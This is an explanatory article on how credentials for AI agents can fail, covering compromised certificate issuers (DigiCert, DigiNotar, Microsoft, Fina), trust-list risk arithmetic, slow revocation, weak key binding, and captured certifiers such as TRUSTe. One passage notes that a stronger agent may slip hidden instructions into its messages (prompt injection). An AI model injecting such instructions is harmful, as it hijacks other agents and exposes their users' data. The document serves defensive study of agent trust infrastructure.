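# How Credentials for AI Agents Fail: Compromised Issuers, Slow Revocation, Weak Key Binding and Misapplied Certification

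## What does a credential prove about an AI agent?

A credential for an AI agent is a digitally signed statement about that agent, for example that it passed a certain test on a certain date. It lets two parties with no history together do business. An AI agent is a system, now usually running on a language model, that plans and carries out tasks in open-ended settings, such as comparing products on several websites and then buying one. When two companies' agents first meet, their conversation alone reveals little about either one, because a well-made agent, a carelessly made one and a fraudulent one can all write the same polite opening message. A signed statement from a third party can supply some of the missing information, as paper certificates have long done for electricians and ships.

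The issuer signs the statement and must withdraw it if it stops being valid. The holder, here usually the agent, keeps the credential and presents it. The verifier checks the credential and decides whether to rely on it. Each verifier keeps a trust list of the issuers whose signatures it accepts. A "verifiable credential" is a credential in a standard format that software can check.

Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent receives an offer of surgical gloves from a supplier's agent it has never dealt with. The offer comes with a signed credential in which a security auditing firm states that the supplier's agent passed a security audit for order processing. This matters to the hospital because its own agent will hand over delivery and payment details to place the order, and an agent that outsiders can easily hijack might leak them. Besides the auditor's claim, the credential contains the auditor's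 name, an identifier and a public key for the supplier's agent, an expiry date, and a web address where anyone can check whether the auditor has withdrawn the credential.

### What a digital signature shows

A digital signature uses a pair of very long numbers, called keys, which the auditor's computer generates together. The auditor keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a credential, software uses the private key and the credential's text to calculate a string of characters, the signature, which it attaches to the text. Anyone can then use the public key to check the signature against the text. The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced that signature for that text. With keys of adequate length, nobody can feasibly calculate the private key from the public one.

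A digital signature depends on every character of the text, whereas an ink signature looks much the same on every page and a forger can trace it. If the supplier changed "order processing" to "payment processing", or pasted the signature under another agent's name, the second calculation would fail.

A valid signature therefore shows that someone able to use the auditor's private key signed exactly these words. It does not show who used the key. It also does not show whether any audit took place, because a false statement can be signed and verified in the same way as a true one. Anyone can generate a key pair and publish the public key under any name, so the hospital has to know beforehand which public key belongs to the real auditor. It keeps that key in its trust list.

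### The verifier's checks

The hospital's software must make six checks. Ordinary code can run most of them before the offer reaches the language model, which is safer because such code behaves the same way every time. *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), from a community group of the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains sign-in standards, urged this kind of priority on NIST, the US standards institute.

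The software first checks the signature. If the check fails, either the text has changed since signing or the signer never had the auditor's key, so the software discards the credential. Next, it looks for the auditor on the hospital's trust list. A validly signed credential from an unknown firm gives the hospital no assurance, because the supplier could have set up the firm itself. The software needs only a clock to check the expiry date, but to find out whether the auditor has revoked the credential, or withdrawn it early, it must fetch a current list from the address in the credential or query the auditor's server.

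A credential is also an easily copied file, so the hospital's software sends the supplier's agent a fresh random number, which the agent must sign with the private key belonging to the credential.

The last check is whether the claim fits the task. The audit covered order processing and the hospital is about to place an order, so the claim appears to fit. If the supplier's agent had instead asked for patient records to forecast demand, the same credential would have passed the first five checks but been irrelevant to the request. The verifier has to interpret what the claim means for this check, unless it has agreed with the issuer in advance on codes for what an audit covers.

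A verifier also needs a rule for failed checks. The OpenID Foundation group wants systems to "fail closed", meaning they refuse when they cannot validate an issuer, and warns against silently falling back on manual settings or previously stored keys.

### What has to be true

Even if the supplier's credential passes every check, the hospital is justified in relying on it only if five things are true. The checks provide much more evidence about some of these than others.

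| What must be true | The nearest check | What that check leaves open | The failure that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody misused the issuer's key | Signature | Who used the key | Compromised issuer: an outsider has credentials signed in its name |
| The issuer checked the claim | Trust list | Whether the issuer did the work this time | Compromised issuer, in the sense of a corrupted one: it signs what it has not properly checked |
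| The claim is still true | Expiry and revocation status | Changes that the issuer has not noticed or not yet announced | Slow revocation |
| The presenter is the subject | Proof of key control | Whether somebody else has got the use of the key | Weak key binding |
| The claim covers this use | Fit of claim to task | Whether the issuer meant what the verifier takes the words to mean | Misapplied certification |

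The four failures break five conditions because an issuer can fail a verifier in two ways. In issuer compromise, an outsider can get credentials signed in the issuer's name. In issuer capture, the issuer itself signs statements it has not properly checked, because approval serves its interests. Both look the same to the hospital, which sees a valid signature from a firm on the list. A thief with the auditor's private key could certify a supplier that no auditor had examined, put his own public key in the credential, and pass all six checks until someone noticed the theft.

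When the offer arrives, the software cannot check whether the auditor did its work. The hospital made that judgment, well or badly, when someone added the auditor to the trust list.

The claim "This agent passed an audit on 1 June" can never become false, but the hospital infers from it that today's agent still has the properties the auditor found, and that inference can go out of date. Agents change in more ways than most software because the operator can swap the model, rewrite the standing instructions or connect a new tool. The OpenID Foundation group considers it unresolved whether an updated agent keeps its identity or needs a new one.

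The word "agent" is imprecise. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of roughly 80 sources on standards, products and regulation, separates four things that can have an identity: the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running process on a particular machine, and the authority delegated by a person or organisation. It argues that mixing them up leads to solutions that do not match the problem. The auditor in the example may have examined the configured agent, while the key in the credential identifies a process on a server. If a credential does not specify which of the four it describes, the fourth condition is hard even to state.

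The same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so, as Otsuka and colleagues put it, a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. If all five conditions hold, the hospital is entitled to believe the auditor's claim, but no check of the credential can guarantee that this particular order will go well.

### Which claims could an issuer certify?

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairly full account of what certification for agents might involve. The paper covers the technical systems and shared protocols outside an agent that shape its dealings with others, which it compares to traffic lights and speed cameras rather than driver training. It defines certification, one such system, as the tools for making, verifying and revoking certificates about agents. Verification involves checking both whether the claims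 are true and whether the certificate belongs to the agent one is dealing with. The nearest existing equivalent is the certificate a website uses to show that it owns its domain name.

The claims in a credential could come from an agent's user, the company that deploys it or an outside auditor. They could concern a single agent instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, memory and tools. Chan and colleagues think the instance is a useful unit because two copies of the same agent can serve different people and behave differently, so they may deserve different treatment.

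They offer four examples of what a certificate might contain:

- the tools the agent can use;
- its capabilities, including any that its operators added after training;
- how much autonomy it has authority to exercise, and so how regularly a human reviews its actions;
- how it handles sensitive information, for instance whether it follows a protocol for deleting such information from memory after use.

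A user might want credentials to state agents' capabilities so that their own agent can deal only with agents no stronger than itself. A stronger agent may be better at slipping hidden instructions into its messages, an attack known as prompt injection. The capability claim is the hardest of the four to support. An issuer could read a list of tools from the agent's configuration, but establishing its capabilities would probably require analysing its behaviour logs, and Chan and colleagues regard doing that without exposing private data as an open problem. They are also cautious about the autonomy claim, because agents under regular human oversight could be more trustworthy but are not necessarily so.

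Under their rule, issuers should certify only what people can feasibly know, given the state of the science. Whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint may not be knowable in this sense, and certifying that it won't would create a false sense of security. The supplier's credential is limited enough to meet this standard, because "passed a security audit for order processing" describes an event that the auditor took part in, while "is secure" would be a prediction about every future attack.

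Chan and colleagues see benefits beyond the single transaction. If buyers prefer agents certified as having good properties, developers have a reason to build them in. An auditor could also certify after the fact that an attacker had injected instructions into an agent, which might support a claim for reversing the transaction.

They also see cases where a verifier hardly needs a certificate because it can test the work directly. A company that buys code from an unknown agent can run software to check whether the code is correct. The hospital could likewise inspect the gloves and pay on delivery. But certification is worth paying for when inspecting the goods would not reveal the harm. The hospital's audit was meant to check whether the supplier's agent leaked payment details, which no inspection of the gloves would show.

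Chan and colleagues list as open research questions how a verifier can tell that a certificate matches the agent instance it is dealing with, and when an issuer should revoke a certificate, since claims about an agent's future behaviour may become outdated the longer it runs. They also warn that issuers may be incompetent or captured, citing the website privacy certifier TRUSTe as an example.

### Agent credentials in late 2026

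Few agents carry anything like the supplier's credential. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as parties with their own identity, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are in effect fixed passwords for software. In August 2026, *Back to the Future*, a post on NIST's security blog, described people giving agents their own login details as a common pattern. It recommended giving each agent a unique identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

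NIST's work on the subject is mostly preparatory. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the programme note for Galluzzo's talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on preventing the misuse of access tokens, the digital passes that let software into a service. These help against theft, but a stranger still can't tell from a well-guarded token whether an agent passed an audit.

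The OpenID Foundation group addresses the hospital's problem more directly. It attributes many current risks to failures of "trust governance" rather than encryption, because companies decide whom to trust using improvised lists, register keys by hand and have weak ways of withdrawing them. The group points to OpenID Federation, a standard in which authorities called trust anchors publish signed information about the parties they vouch for. A verifier's software can follow a chain of signatures from an unfamiliar issuer to an anchor it already accepts. The standard also provides "trust marks", machine-checkable evidence that somebody has vetted a party against a recognised baseline. The supplier's agent presents roughly this kind of evidence.

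The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains the general standard for verifiable credentials, which can carry claims about people, companies or software. It was still collecting opinions on agents in October, when *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026) set out ideas for discussion at the consortium's main annual meeting. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that identifying agents was also a recurring theme at the latest meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's basic protocols.

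These efforts do not yet form a system. In April, Otsuka and colleagues rated the main standards and judged only one family ready for production, the standards that identify running processes. These authenticate the software but do not determine what it may do. No standard covered an agent's whole life from enrolment to withdrawal. In November, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) still reported no known design that combined a checkable agent identity, trust between organisations, evidence of which model and instructions are running, permission checks on each action and a tamper-evident record.

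Even with better formats, someone has to sign the credentials. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute for the country's industry department, concludes that the technical components are mature as standards but that no widely trusted issuer exists to make agent credentials meaningful. A commercial platform can issue credentials to its own agents, but it has no incentive to issue them to agents it does not control, and people who host their own agents have no comparable issuer. The report suggests that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to convene one, but says none has taken this on. The US official Doug Cossa said in August that federal agencies also had no unified system for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs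 for AI Agents* (2026).

The finding applies to open environments, where agents meet under no common authority. Within one company, or in a marketplace whose members have agreed to shared rules, the operator can act as issuer. Payment networks have made some progress within their own systems. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which Reid and colleagues describe, started in Australia in January 2026 and lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. Recognising an agent's purchase is a much narrower task than vouching for the agent's security.

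Reid and colleagues take Let's Encrypt, the free and automated issuer of website certificates that helped make encrypted connections near-universal, as a model for what is missing. The comparison may be too hopeful for a credential like the supplier's. Let's Encrypt certifies control of a domain name, which a computer can test in seconds at almost no cost, while a security audit takes skilled people and money. An issuer modeled on Let's Encrypt could therefore give every agent a verified name without settling who would pay for the audits. For now, a hospital that wanted to rely on such a credential would have to choose its auditors itself, one firm at a time.

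## What happens when an attacker gains control of an issuer?

Each auditor the hospital adds to its trust list is another firm an attacker could break into and use to vouch for their own agent. Few agents carry credentials yet, so the best evidence on issuer compromise comes from older systems that use the same kind of signature, mainly the certificates that identify websites and software publishers. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates.

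### Stealing the key and misusing the issuing process

An attacker who steals the issuer's private key can copy it to his own computer and sign any credentials he likes for as long as verifiers accept that key. The issuer has no record of the false credentials because it took no part in making them.

An attacker can also get the issuer's own systems to sign for him without stealing the key, for instance by taking over an employee's account or a server that sends signing requests. He can then obtain only the credentials those systems are able to issue. Once the issuer shuts him out, he cannot get new ones, but those he already has keep working until verifiers start rejecting them.

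Whether the attacker stole the issuer's key or misused its issuing process matters most in the clean-up. If the key was stolen, the issuer has to retire it, which also invalidates the honest credentials that depend on it. The issuer can respond to misuse of the issuing process by revoking only the false credentials, provided it can reliably identify them from its records.

The hospital can't detect any of this, because a valid signature doesn't show who used the key. Checking the auditor's server for revocation doesn't help while the auditor is unaware of the theft. The auditor can more easily detect a forged credential, because it can compare the credential with its records of what it meant to issue.

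### DigiCert, April 2026

DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, issues code-signing certificates as well as website certificates. Software companies use code-signing certificates to sign their programs so that Windows can identify the publisher. Criminals want these certificates because Windows is less likely to block a signed program. The April 2026 attackers obtained "Extended Validation" certificates, which certificate authorities issue after stricter checks on a company's identity.

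*DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise (Mozilla Bug 2033170)* (NewMaxx, 2026) follows the timeline in the incident report that DigiCert published in Mozilla's public tracker for certificate authorities. On 2 April, somebody posing as a customer opened a chat with DigiCert's support team and sent a ZIP file that supposedly held a screenshot. It contained a .scr file, a Windows screensaver that runs like any other program. Security software blocked four attempts to deliver it, but the fifth infected a support analyst's machine. DigiCert admitted that the protection on this machine was set below the company's own standard, according to *DigiCert breach via malicious screensaver file* (Help Net Security, 2026). Staff found the infection the next day, isolated the machine and concluded that they had contained the incident.

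The same trick worked on another analyst, whose machine lacked the company's security software and so raised no alarm. The investigators had not checked whether every exposed employee had that software. According to VPN Central's *DigiCert breach exposed EV code signing certificates*, DigiCert found this machine only on 14 April, eleven days after it had isolated the first one.

The analysts could not issue certificates, but the support portal let them view a customer's account as the customer would see it. This view showed the initialization codes for orders that DigiCert had approved and the customer had not yet collected, although it did not let analysts place or manage orders. A customer normally uses such a code to activate the hardware token that will hold its signing key, but anyone with the code for an approved order could obtain the certificate. The attacker used these codes to collect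 certificates meant for real companies, then signed malware in those companies' names.

DigiCert had approved genuine orders, but the attacker collected the resulting certificates. DigiCert's signing key was not stolen, and its checks on the companies had not failed. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its threat model did not cover an attacker reading the codes through an analyst's account. The portal's sign-in method recognised the analyst's device, so it did not stop the attacker, who was working from that device.

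From 5 April, outsiders reported malware carrying DigiCert's certificates, but DigiCert's support team at first handled the reports as routine complaints. *Introducing CylindricalCanine* (Walton, 2026) describes how the security firm Expel had tracked this malware for years through the certificates its makers used. In April the makers switched to DigiCert certificates, some of them in the names of companies that had held valid ones before. Expel reported this to DigiCert, and on 14 April the incident team reopened the investigation and found the infected machine. DigiCert called itself "lucky" that a researcher had reported the misuse and kept working with its support staff.

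DigiCert revoked 60 certificates. It tied 27 to the attacker, 11 through reports from outsiders and 16 through its own investigation. It revoked the other 33 as a precaution, because the attacker might have seen their codes and DigiCert could not confirm that the customers controlled them. In a brief public notice, DigiCert (2026) describes the certificates as "quickly revoked". That is fair if measured from when DigiCert identified each certificate, because it revoked each one less than 24 hours later. But the last revocation came on 17 April, twelve days after the first outside report.

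SecurityWeek reports that DigiCert has since hidden the codes from support staff, tightened sign-in for administrative work and restricted the file types that customers can send. A firm that certified AI agents would have similar weak points, because it too would need a help desk, customer accounts and a way of delivering renewals. The breach did not involve broken cryptography, which is fairly typical. Ben Wilson reviewed 141 incident reports by certificate authorities from January and February 2026 in a post to Mozilla's mailing list, and most of the incidents were not caused by cryptographic weakness.

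### DigiNotar, Microsoft and Fina

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, kept its keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs data on request without releasing the key. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's investigation of the breach, describes how an intruder got round this protection. He entered through DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011 and by 1 July had reached the network containing its certificate-management servers. Staff had to activate each key with a smartcard, but at least some keys were already active because the servers were automatically signing lists of revoked certificates. On 10 July the intruder began issuing his own certificates. The investigators identified 531 and could not rule out more.

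DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, when staff repaired an automatic test that compared issued certificates with the company's office records. They revoked the false certificates they knew of, and by the end of the month they believed the matter was over. But they had missed a certificate that was valid for Google's websites, and for weeks an attacker used it to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. The certificate was discovered on 28 August, after a user asked on a Google forum about a warning in Chrome, which made an extra check on Google's own certificates beyond the standard ones.

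Nobody could separate DigiNotar's good certificates from its bad ones, because the intruder had tampered with the activity logs, which were on the same servers he controlled. The issuing software may also have been able to produce false certificates that matched genuine ones, including the serial number and dates, in everything but the public key and its identifier. The Dutch government and most browser makers therefore withdrew trust from the whole company, which was bankrupt within the month. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticised DigiNotar for not reporting the attack promptly to customers or the authorities.

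Microsoft's login system signs tokens, which show a mail server that a user has logged in. In 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state signed its own tokens with a Microsoft key from 2016, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry. The group used these tokens to read mail at 22 organisations, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft pursued 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key, but nine months later it still did not know.

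Microsoft had meant to retire this key in March 2021. But it replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm for keys that were too old. The State Department, a customer, discovered the intrusion through an alert it had written itself, using a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. The Board thought Microsoft could probably have caught the forgeries on its own if it had looked for tokens that did not match the way its systems generated them.

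Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a small Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address where Cloudflare runs a service that looks up website addresses for millions of devices. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) quotes Fina's explanation that it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems, and nobody has found an attacker. Fina also said that the matching private keys had never left its control and no longer existed, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Someone with one of those keys who could also divert internet traffic might have impersonated Cloudflare's service to any device that trusted Fina. Cloudflare found no evidence that this happened.

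Outsiders supplied crucial evidence in all four cases. Agent credentials might give them much less to notice, which is worrying. Researchers collect malware and look up who signed it, and a browser can warn its user, but a credential that one agent presents privately to another leaves no such trace. If the gloves arrived on time, the hospital might never connect a later leak of its payment details with a false audit.

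### The arithmetic of a long trust list

If the hospital gives every signature on its list the same weight, an attacker needs only one compromised issuer. Suppose the hospital accepts 50 issuers, each with an illustrative 1% chance of being compromised in any year, and that these events are independent. The chance that all 50 stay safe for a year is 0.99^50, so the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Over five years it rises to about 92%.

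Real lists can be longer. Unmitigated Risk (2025), a blog about certificate governance, puts the number of certificate authorities in Microsoft's programme at well over a hundred. With exactly a hundred, the same assumptions give 63%. Microsoft trusted Fina, which had only about 201 unexpired certificates, but Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not. An attacker who can use a small issuer with poor controls does not need to break into a large one like DigiCert. The blog points out that public records of past mistakes can help attackers find weak issuers.

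The hospital could ask for signatures from two independent issuers on the same claim, so an attacker would need to control at least two. The chance that none of the 50 issuers is compromised is about 0.605, and the chance that exactly one is compromised is 50 × 0.01 × 0.99^49, or about 0.306. The chance that at least two are compromised is therefore 1 − 0.605 − 0.306, or about 9%.

| What the hospital accepts | What must go wrong | Chance in a year |
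|---|---|---|
| Any one of 50 issuers | At least one compromise | 39% |
| Any one of 10 issuers | At least one compromise | 10% |
| Any one of 5 issuers | At least one compromise | 5% |
| Any two of 50 issuers | At least two compromises | 9% |
| Two issuers named in advance | Both compromised | 0.01% |

Cutting the list to ten issuers protects the hospital almost as well as requiring two signatures from a list of 50, and no supplier has to pay for a second audit. But the hospital then turns away honest suppliers whose auditors are no longer on the list. Naming two particular issuers for each kind of claim is far safer than either option, because the attacker can't choose which pair to target. However, it gives those two firms considerable market power, and the hospital can't buy anything if one of them stops working.

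The 9% overstates the danger in one way, because it counts any two compromises in the same year, even if they happen months apart and are carried out by different attackers. But assuming that issuers fail independently can understate the danger by much more. DigiCert's breach yielded certificates from four issuing authorities, two of them branded GoGetSSL and Verokey. A verifier that required one signature from each brand might have seemed to be relying on two independent issuers, when both used the same support portal. Attackers can also move from one issuer to the next. At DigiNotar, investigators found a signature in the intruder's code that had also turned up after a breach three months earlier at another certificate authority, Comodo.

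Suppose the 50 issuers are 25 pairs, each pair sharing one back office, and each back office has a 1% chance of compromise. The chance that at least one issuer is compromised falls to 1 − 0.99^25, about 22%. But because issuers now fail in pairs, the chance that at least two are compromised is also 22%, instead of the 9% for independent issuers. If the attacker can use any such pair, the second signature adds no protection. The hospital should therefore find out whether the two auditors share owners, software or hosting, or rely on the same test results, before it pays for a second signature.

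### Limiting what an attacker can do

Issuers usually start by keeping the signing key in a hardware security module, which makes the key much harder to steal. An attacker then has to misuse the issuing process instead, and normally can no longer sign once the issuer shuts him out. DigiNotar's module did not prevent such misuse because it could not distinguish an intruder's requests from legitimate ones, which came from the same servers. Keeping the key offline until staff need it is safer, but an issuer that wants to certify agents automatically at any hour has to keep a key active.

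Replacing keys regularly limits the damage if one leaks. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft's 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if the company had kept replacing its keys or had an alarm for old ones.

The issuer can also split the power to sign, so that no single account or machine is enough. The simplest way is to require two employees to approve each credential from separate devices. A cryptographic version, called a threshold signature, divides the private key into shares held by different machines. For example, any three out of five machines can produce a signature together without ever assembling the whole key in one place. An attacker must then break into three machines, which helps only if the machines differ enough that the same attack doesn't work on all of them. Each machine must also check the request for itself, or the group will sign the same false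 statements a single machine would.

At DigiCert, a second approver for each order would have changed nothing, since the orders were genuine. The company needed to ensure that seeing a code was not enough to use it. NewMaxx recommends two-person control over any portal operation that creates credentials, which would include the collection step. These controls require time and staff, a minor burden for an audit that takes weeks but a major one for an issuer that hopes to serve millions of agents cheaply.

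Verifiers can also protect themselves by limiting what each issuer may certify. The hospital's trust list could allow one firm to vouch for security audits and another only for company names. If only five of the 50 issuers on the list may certify audits, the chance that an attacker can obtain a false audit credential drops from 39% to about 5%.

Limits on what an issuer can vouch for have to be enforced in software as well as set in policy. Microsoft's stolen key was for consumer accounts and should not have given access to government departments' mail. But Microsoft had begun publishing consumer and organisation keys in one place without adequately updating the software that was supposed to distinguish them, so the mail system accepted the consumer key for both kinds of account. Unmitigated Risk calls for tighter limits on small certificate authorities for a similar reason. A Croatian issuer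 with a couple of hundred certificates could vouch for an American company's address on Windows machines everywhere.

### Public logs

The defences so far make false credentials rarer or less useful, but they do not reveal the ones that get through. Certificate Transparency, which the DigiNotar breach helped bring about, reveals false website certificates by making issuance public. Several independent organisations run logs of certificates. Before a certificate goes into use, the issuer sends it to the logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp as proof of receipt. Many modern browsers refuse a certificate without such proof from at least two logs. The owner of a website can then watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

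An attacker who has stolen a signing key can still make a false certificate, but to use it against those browsers, they have to put it on public record, where the victim may see it. If this system had existed in 2011, Google could have spotted the false certificate for its websites without waiting for a user in Iran to notice a problem.

The logs accept false certificates as well as true ones, so they only help if someone reads them and acts. Fina's certificates were in the logs for up to eighteen months before anyone raised a public alarm. Cloudflare runs one of these logs and a monitoring service that warns its customers about suspicious certificates. But the service did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1, and it produced so many unhelpful alerts that Cloudflare had not switched it on for all its own domains. In early September 2025, two people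 reported the problem through the company's official channel, but staff misjudged both reports. The team noticed the problem only when it appeared on a public mailing list.

It was also fortunate that Fina logged the certificates. Browsers require proof of logging, but most software that looks up website addresses does not, so an attacker targeting that software could have kept the certificate secret. Unmitigated Risk still argues that the episode is encouraging, because many such mistakes would stay invisible without the logs, and nobody knows how many attackers the risk of exposure has deterred.

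A log would have been less help against the DigiCert attack. The companies whose certificates the attacker collected had ordered certificates, so an entry in their name would have looked normal. To detect the attack, they would have had to notice that the public key in the entry was not theirs.

Agent credentials have no widely used equivalent of the logs that record website certificates, because no complete system for them exists yet. An agent that runs behind a website benefits from those logs, but they cover only the domain name's certificate, not a claim that the agent passed an audit.

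Certificate Transparency would be difficult to copy. It works largely because domain owners have a reason to watch for false certificates for their own sites. A thief who uses an auditor's key to certify an invented supplier impersonates only the auditor. The auditor would therefore have to watch the log, comparing every entry under its key with its own list of completed audits. DigiNotar's automatic test did much the same internally, and it found the intruder's certificates as soon as it was running again. An intruder on the issuing servers could not easily switch off the comparison if it ran on a separate system.

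Privacy is another difficulty. A public list of every audited agent might reveal which suppliers a company uses or which products it is about to launch. The log could instead store only a fingerprint of each credential, a short code calculated from its text. The auditor could still detect an entry it had not made, while outsiders would learn little more than how many credentials the auditor issues.

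The log would also need enforcement. A few browser makers were able to impose Certificate Transparency on the web by refusing certificates without proof of logging. Outside closed marketplaces and payment networks, nobody has comparable control over agent credentials, so each verifier would have to decide to require logging. A hospital that also accepted unlogged credentials would gain very little from the log, because a thief with the auditor's key would leave the forged credentials out of it.

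## Can an issuer be untrustworthy without being hacked?

Issuer capture, in which an issuer approves applicants it has not properly checked, can happen without theft or bribery. The auditor in the hospital's example might skip half the tests because the supplier is in a hurry, or pass a borderline result because the supplier renews its contract every year. A captured issuer signs these credentials intentionally, so safeguards against unintended signing, such as guarded keys, second approvers and public logs, are little help.

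The party that wants a credential usually pays for it. A hospital that paid to audit a supplier's agent could not easily charge the other hospitals that benefit from the result, whereas the supplier can show one credential to all its customers. But the supplier then also chooses the auditor, and it can look for one that works fast and rarely refuses anybody, so strict auditors lose business to lax ones. The hospital would prefer a strict auditor but cannot identify one, because the test results stay with the auditor and the supplier.

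A long trust list makes this worse. If the hospital accepts 50 issuers, a supplier that expects to fail an honest audit only has to find the laxest one. Requiring signatures from two issuers helps less here than it does against thieves, because the supplier can go to the two laxest.

### When a false approval pays

Suppose an auditor knows that an applicant should fail. It gains by approving the applicant anyway when the fee exceeds the probability of detection times the penalty:

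F > p × L

Here F is the fee the auditor would lose by refusing, p is the probability that somebody discovers the false approval and holds the auditor responsible, and L is what the auditor would then lose, including fines, damages and future business. If F is $10,000 and L is $500,000, p must exceed 2% to deter the auditor. At 1%, the auditor expects to lose $5,000 and is still $5,000 ahead.

The 2% threshold rises quickly in a more realistic example. An auditor paid regardless of what it finds still risks losing the client's future fees. A small firm cannot pay a penalty larger than its total assets. If one middleman sends the auditor most of its clients, refusing one of them may put all the others at risk. The amounts below are illustrative.

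| What the auditor risks by refusing | Most it can lose if caught | Detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| One fee of $10,000 | $500,000 | 2% |
| Five years of fees, $50,000 | $500,000 | 10% |
| One fee of $10,000 | $50,000, all the firm owns | 20% |
| A middleman's referrals, worth $200,000 | $500,000 | 40% |

The condition leaves out the cost of the audit. An auditor that does not do the work saves that cost on every applicant and may never learn which of them should have failed. The condition also assumes that approval is a deliberate calculation, but people's judgment can be biased without one. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study of pollution auditors, cites psychological research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.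 It also cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake, as the condition predicts.

### The TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe, the privacy certifier that Chan and colleagues cited as a warning, sold seals that websites displayed on their sign-up and checkout pages. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it. Edelman used results from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. Its software entered a new email address in each web form it found and counted the messages that came back. It also installed programs from the sites on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

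Among roughly half a million of the most popular websites, 924 had the TRUSTe seal. By SiteAdvisor's measure, 50 of these (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests. Signing up at one certified site led to 485 emails a week.

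A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's counts, 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites held the seal, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones.

Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which bad parties are more likely to come forward than good ones. For example, an issuer might approve every applicant from a pool of 100 suppliers' agents, 90 of them sound and 10 unsound. The operators of the unsound agents badly need a credential, so eight of the 10 apply, while only 30 of the 90 sound agents' operators do. Of the 38 certified agents, 21% are then unsound, compared with 3% of the 62 uncertified ones. A hospital that preferred certified agents would be more likely to choose an unsound one than a hospital that chose at random from all 100.

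TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every site had to make changes before receiving the seal. Even if both claims are true, Edelman's result could stand, because a certifier can turn away one applicant in eight and still certify a worse group of sites than those without its seal. A better objection is that Edelman measured something other than what TRUSTe certified. TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy policies and, according to Edelman's summary, set no limit on bundled adware or the number of emails, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The study shows that the seal was a poor guide to safety, but it cannot show how often TRUSTe ignored its own standards.

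Edelman reports that TRUSTe revoked only two certifications in its first ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe had also promised to recertify each member every year. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled and paid $200,000, and the FTC (2015) made the order final the following March.

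The payment comes to less than $200 for each missed review, from a company that had charged up to $7,999 a year for a seal. Skipping reviews could therefore have been profitable even if TRUSTe had been certain of getting caught. Under the order, each future violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $16,000. With a $7,999 fee at risk, even that penalty would deter TRUSTe only if it were more likely than not to be caught.

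Edelman also looked at BBBOnLine, a stricter rival. Like TRUSTe, it charged applicants, in its case up to $7,000 a year, but it evaluated them in detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. Only three of BBBOnLine's 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, about 1%. That is too few to prove much, and the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant, but the comparison suggests that an issuer can charge applicants and still screen them properly. BBBOnLine struggled commercially, however. It had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates, and closed the programme to newcomers, apparently because so few sites had chosen to take part.

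### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Edelman study compares sites that chose to apply with sites that did not. Duflo and colleagues provide stronger evidence of causation because they randomly assigned changes to auditors' incentives and measured the effects.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years running, and could disqualify anyone who filed a false report. Yet factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors had evidently not taken all the readings they reported.

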